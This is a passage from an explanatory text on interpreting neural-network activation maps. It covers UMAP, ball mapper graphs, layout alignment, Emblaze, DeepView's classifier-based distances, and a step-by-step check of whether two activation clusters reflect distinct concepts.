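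Whether the loop appears depends on the radius of the balls. If the balls are too small to reach the next month, the graph is twelve separate nodes. If each ball reaches five months in both directions, two balls cover the whole year and the loop disappears. The radius is harder to choose when the vectors are all nearly the same distance apart, because a radius slightly below that distance leaves each point in its own ball and one slightly above it puts them all in a single ball.

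*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that puts a ball mapper graph next to a UMAP map. They used it on Gemma 2 2B, for which other researchers had published about 65,000 autoencoder features in each of 26 layers. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as kinds of animals and food, and the tool shows only the features whose written explanations resemble them. By default, it shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features.

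In one example, three features related to music albums share a node. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorts the distance between them, so a reader of the map alone could miss the connection. In another example, a node containing features for sugar, honey and bees lies on the boundary between food and animals.

Yan and colleagues describe these examples as a few representative cases. They did not count how often the graph recovers neighbours that UMAP separates, or test whether users reach better conclusions with the graph. Some of the graph's structure may also come from its settings. In the middle layers, it showed many small clusters where UMAP showed two large ones, but a limit of five features per ball favours small groups. Errors in the explanations also matter, because the explanations determine which features the tool retrieves.

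Long paths through the graph can also mislead readers, because the two ends may not be similar even though each step is short. One path in the tool leads from computer science to mathematics through a series of overlapping groups. With Euclidean distance, the centres of two linked balls can be up to two radii apart, so the ends of a ten-link path can be up to 20 radii apart.

### Comparing layers and models

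Researchers often want to know how a group of inputs changes from one layer to the next, or between two models. They can't tell by comparing positions on two separate maps, because UMAP can rotate or flip the layout and rearrange the clusters even when it is run twice on the same vectors. A cluster that moves from the top left to the bottom right may not have changed.

If the same inputs appear on both maps, the software can first rotate one to match the other as well as possible. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be the positions of the same inputs in two centred layouts. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimises

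$$\|XQ-Y\|^2$$

the total squared distance between matching points. There is an exact solution. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits the table *X*ᵀ*Y* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches the axes. The best *Q* is *UV*ᵀ. If one map is the other turned by 90 degrees, the alignment removes the whole difference. But if UMAP has also swapped two of the clusters, no rotation can put them back.

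Li and Scheidegger aligned 15-dimensional layouts in this way to compare GoogLeNet with a newer image network, ResNet-50. In the layers they chose, both networks grouped dogs, food and vehicles similarly, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster in GoogLeNet and were more spread out in ResNet-50. They also followed images through GoogLeNet's layers. Photographs of dogs with people moved from a cluster of people to the main cluster of dogs several layers before photographs of people holding fish joined the other fish. These are hypotheses, and checking the distances in the original activations would show whether UMAP contributed to the differences.

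Emblaze goes further by using AlignedUMAP, which lays out both sets of vectors together and adds a penalty when the same input has different positions. This keeps unchanged groups in place, but it can also make two models look more alike than they are. Emblaze therefore measures change separately, in the original spaces. When the user switches between maps, each point leaves a trail whose width and opacity depend on

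$$1-\frac{|N_A\cap N_B|}{k}$$

where *N_A* and *N_B* are the point's *k* nearest neighbours in the two spaces. By default *k* is 100, so if a point keeps 30 of its neighbours, the value is 0.7. A long, faint trail means that the point moved on the screen but kept most of its neighbours.

Sivaraman and colleagues had three researchers try the tool on their own data. One researcher compared the language model BERT before and after further training on a network of facts. In the original model, colour words were close to phrases such as "blue umbrella", which contain a colour word but don't name a colour. After the further training, many of these phrases were no longer close to the colour words.

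Another researcher used Emblaze to compare five UMAP maps of the same 1,500 mammogram patches, each made from a different random start. One patch labeled "lesion" appeared among normal tissue on four of the maps, and the researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong. With only one map, the researcher could have missed the problem. All three participants thought the tool would be useful in their work, but Sivaraman and colleagues caution that the case studies were not a comprehensive evaluation, since the participants had no similar tool to compare with Emblaze.

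### Projecting by what a classifier distinguishes

All these tools treat a difference between two vectors as equally important whether or not it affects the network's answer. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, instead used the network's answers to define the distances. Their method applies to input images rather than the activations of a middle layer. It draws a straight line between two images *x* and *y*, takes evenly spaced points *p*₀ to *pₙ* along it, and adds up

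$$d(x,y)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,J\big(f(p_{k-1}),f(p_k)\big)+\lambda\,\|p_{k-1}-p_k\|\Big]$$

Here *f*(*p*) is the list of class probabilities that the network produces for *p*, and *J* (the Jensen–Shannon distance) measures how different two such lists are. The constant *λ*, which the researchers set to 0.65, determines how much the ordinary distance between images counts. Because the changes are added up along the line, two images labelled "ship" can still be far apart if the network would classify a point between them as "car".

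DeepView places the images with UMAP using these distances. It then computes an image for each position on a fine grid across the map, as a weighted average of learned reference images. The network classifies each computed image, and DeepView colours the background according to the result. The map therefore shows approximately where the network's classification changes, even where there are no data.

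Schulz and colleagues tested this on 300 small photographs from ten classes. They predicted the network's answer for each photograph from its five nearest neighbours on the map, and were right 96.3% of the time, against 18.3% with an ordinary UMAP map based on Euclidean distance. They also computed an image from each photograph's map position. For photographs they had not used to fit this backward step, the network gave the computed image and the original the same answer 83.3% of the time.

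The 96.3% is less impressive than it looks because the network's answers helped determine the distances. A network that recognised ships only by the water around them could also produce a neat cluster of ships. DeepView shows which inputs the network treats alike, but it gives little weight to differences that don't affect the answer. A clear map is not evidence that the classes are separate in the data.

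The method can still reveal errors that accuracy doesn't. The researchers trained a network on clothing images after adding a small pattern to some of them and changing their labels. The network was 90% accurate on clean images, but on the map, some bags were next to the trousers. Images computed from that area showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers. The researchers already knew about the pattern, so the example doesn't show how easily someone else would have found it.

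Computing the distances for this map of 600 images took about 90 seconds. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so 6,000 images would take about two and a half hours without further approximations.

### Recommended practice

De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations for making and using maps. They suggest choosing the main method to suit the question and comparing its map with those of other methods. They also suggest varying the settings that affect neighbourhood size but leaving technical ones, such as the optimiser's, at their defaults.

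Colouring the points by information the method didn't use can reveal mistakes. For example, if all the activations in a cluster come from passages on one website, the map may reflect that site's formatting. Strange shapes are also worth investigating, since a long, thin one could mean that someone accidentally included the sample numbers in the data.

Both axes of the map should have the same scale, since stretching one changes the apparent distances. t-SNE and UMAP maps should have no tick marks, because readers may use them to measure distances that mean little. Large groups can cover small ones, so the software should draw the large groups first or the points in random order.

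De Bodt and colleagues recommend running clustering programs and classifiers on data with more dimensions rather than on the two map coordinates, and testing every hypothesis independently. They say a published map should come with the software version and settings used to make it, a statement of what else the researchers tried, and maps made in other ways. If the map is central to the argument, they also recommend reporting a quality score.

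### Checking whether two clusters are different concepts

Suppose a researcher maps the activation vectors for the word "bank" in 1,000 passages, where each vector has 2,304 numbers, and sees two clusters. The passages in one seem to be about money and those in the other about rivers. To check whether the clusters correspond to different concepts in the model, the researcher should first ask someone who hasn't seen the map to label the passages by meaning. Using groups outlined on the map instead would bias the later tests, because those groups were chosen for looking separate.

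The next step is to compare the original distances within and between the labelled groups, using both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The difference between the within-group and between-group values may be much smaller than the gap on the map suggests. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

The researcher should then repeat the map with other random seeds, settings and subsets of the passages. If the gap appears on only some of the maps, the original picture is no longer good evidence for the claim, though the claim could still be true, since a poor layout can hide real groups.

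A simple classifier can test whether the difference also appears in new data. The researcher fits a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers to 500 of the passages, then tests it on passages from other sources. The score on the original 500 is not evidence of this, because a classifier with more coordinates than examples can usually fit random labels perfectly. If it gets 180 of 200 new passages right, its accuracy is 90%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The new passages should include novels about money and news reports about rivers, in case the classifier has learned to recognise the type of text.

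High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the two meanings, but it doesn't show that they form two clusters, because a classifier can also split one continuous cloud. In a plot of how the weighted sums for the new passages are distributed, two separate peaks support the claim of two clusters, while a single broad peak suggests a gradual change.

Finally, the researcher can change the activations to test whether the model uses the difference. For example, they can subtract the average vector for the money passages from the average for the river passages, and add the result to the activation for "bank" in a new passage about money. If the model then predicts words such as "shore" more often and "loan" less often, it probably uses this difference to tell the meanings apart. Adding a random vector of the same length should have much less effect, and subtracting the original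 vector in passages about rivers should shift predictions toward money.

If the test shows no effect, the model may still distinguish the two meanings, because later layers can recover the topic from the surrounding words. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with sentences such as "They walked to the bank", where the other words give few clues to the meaning.
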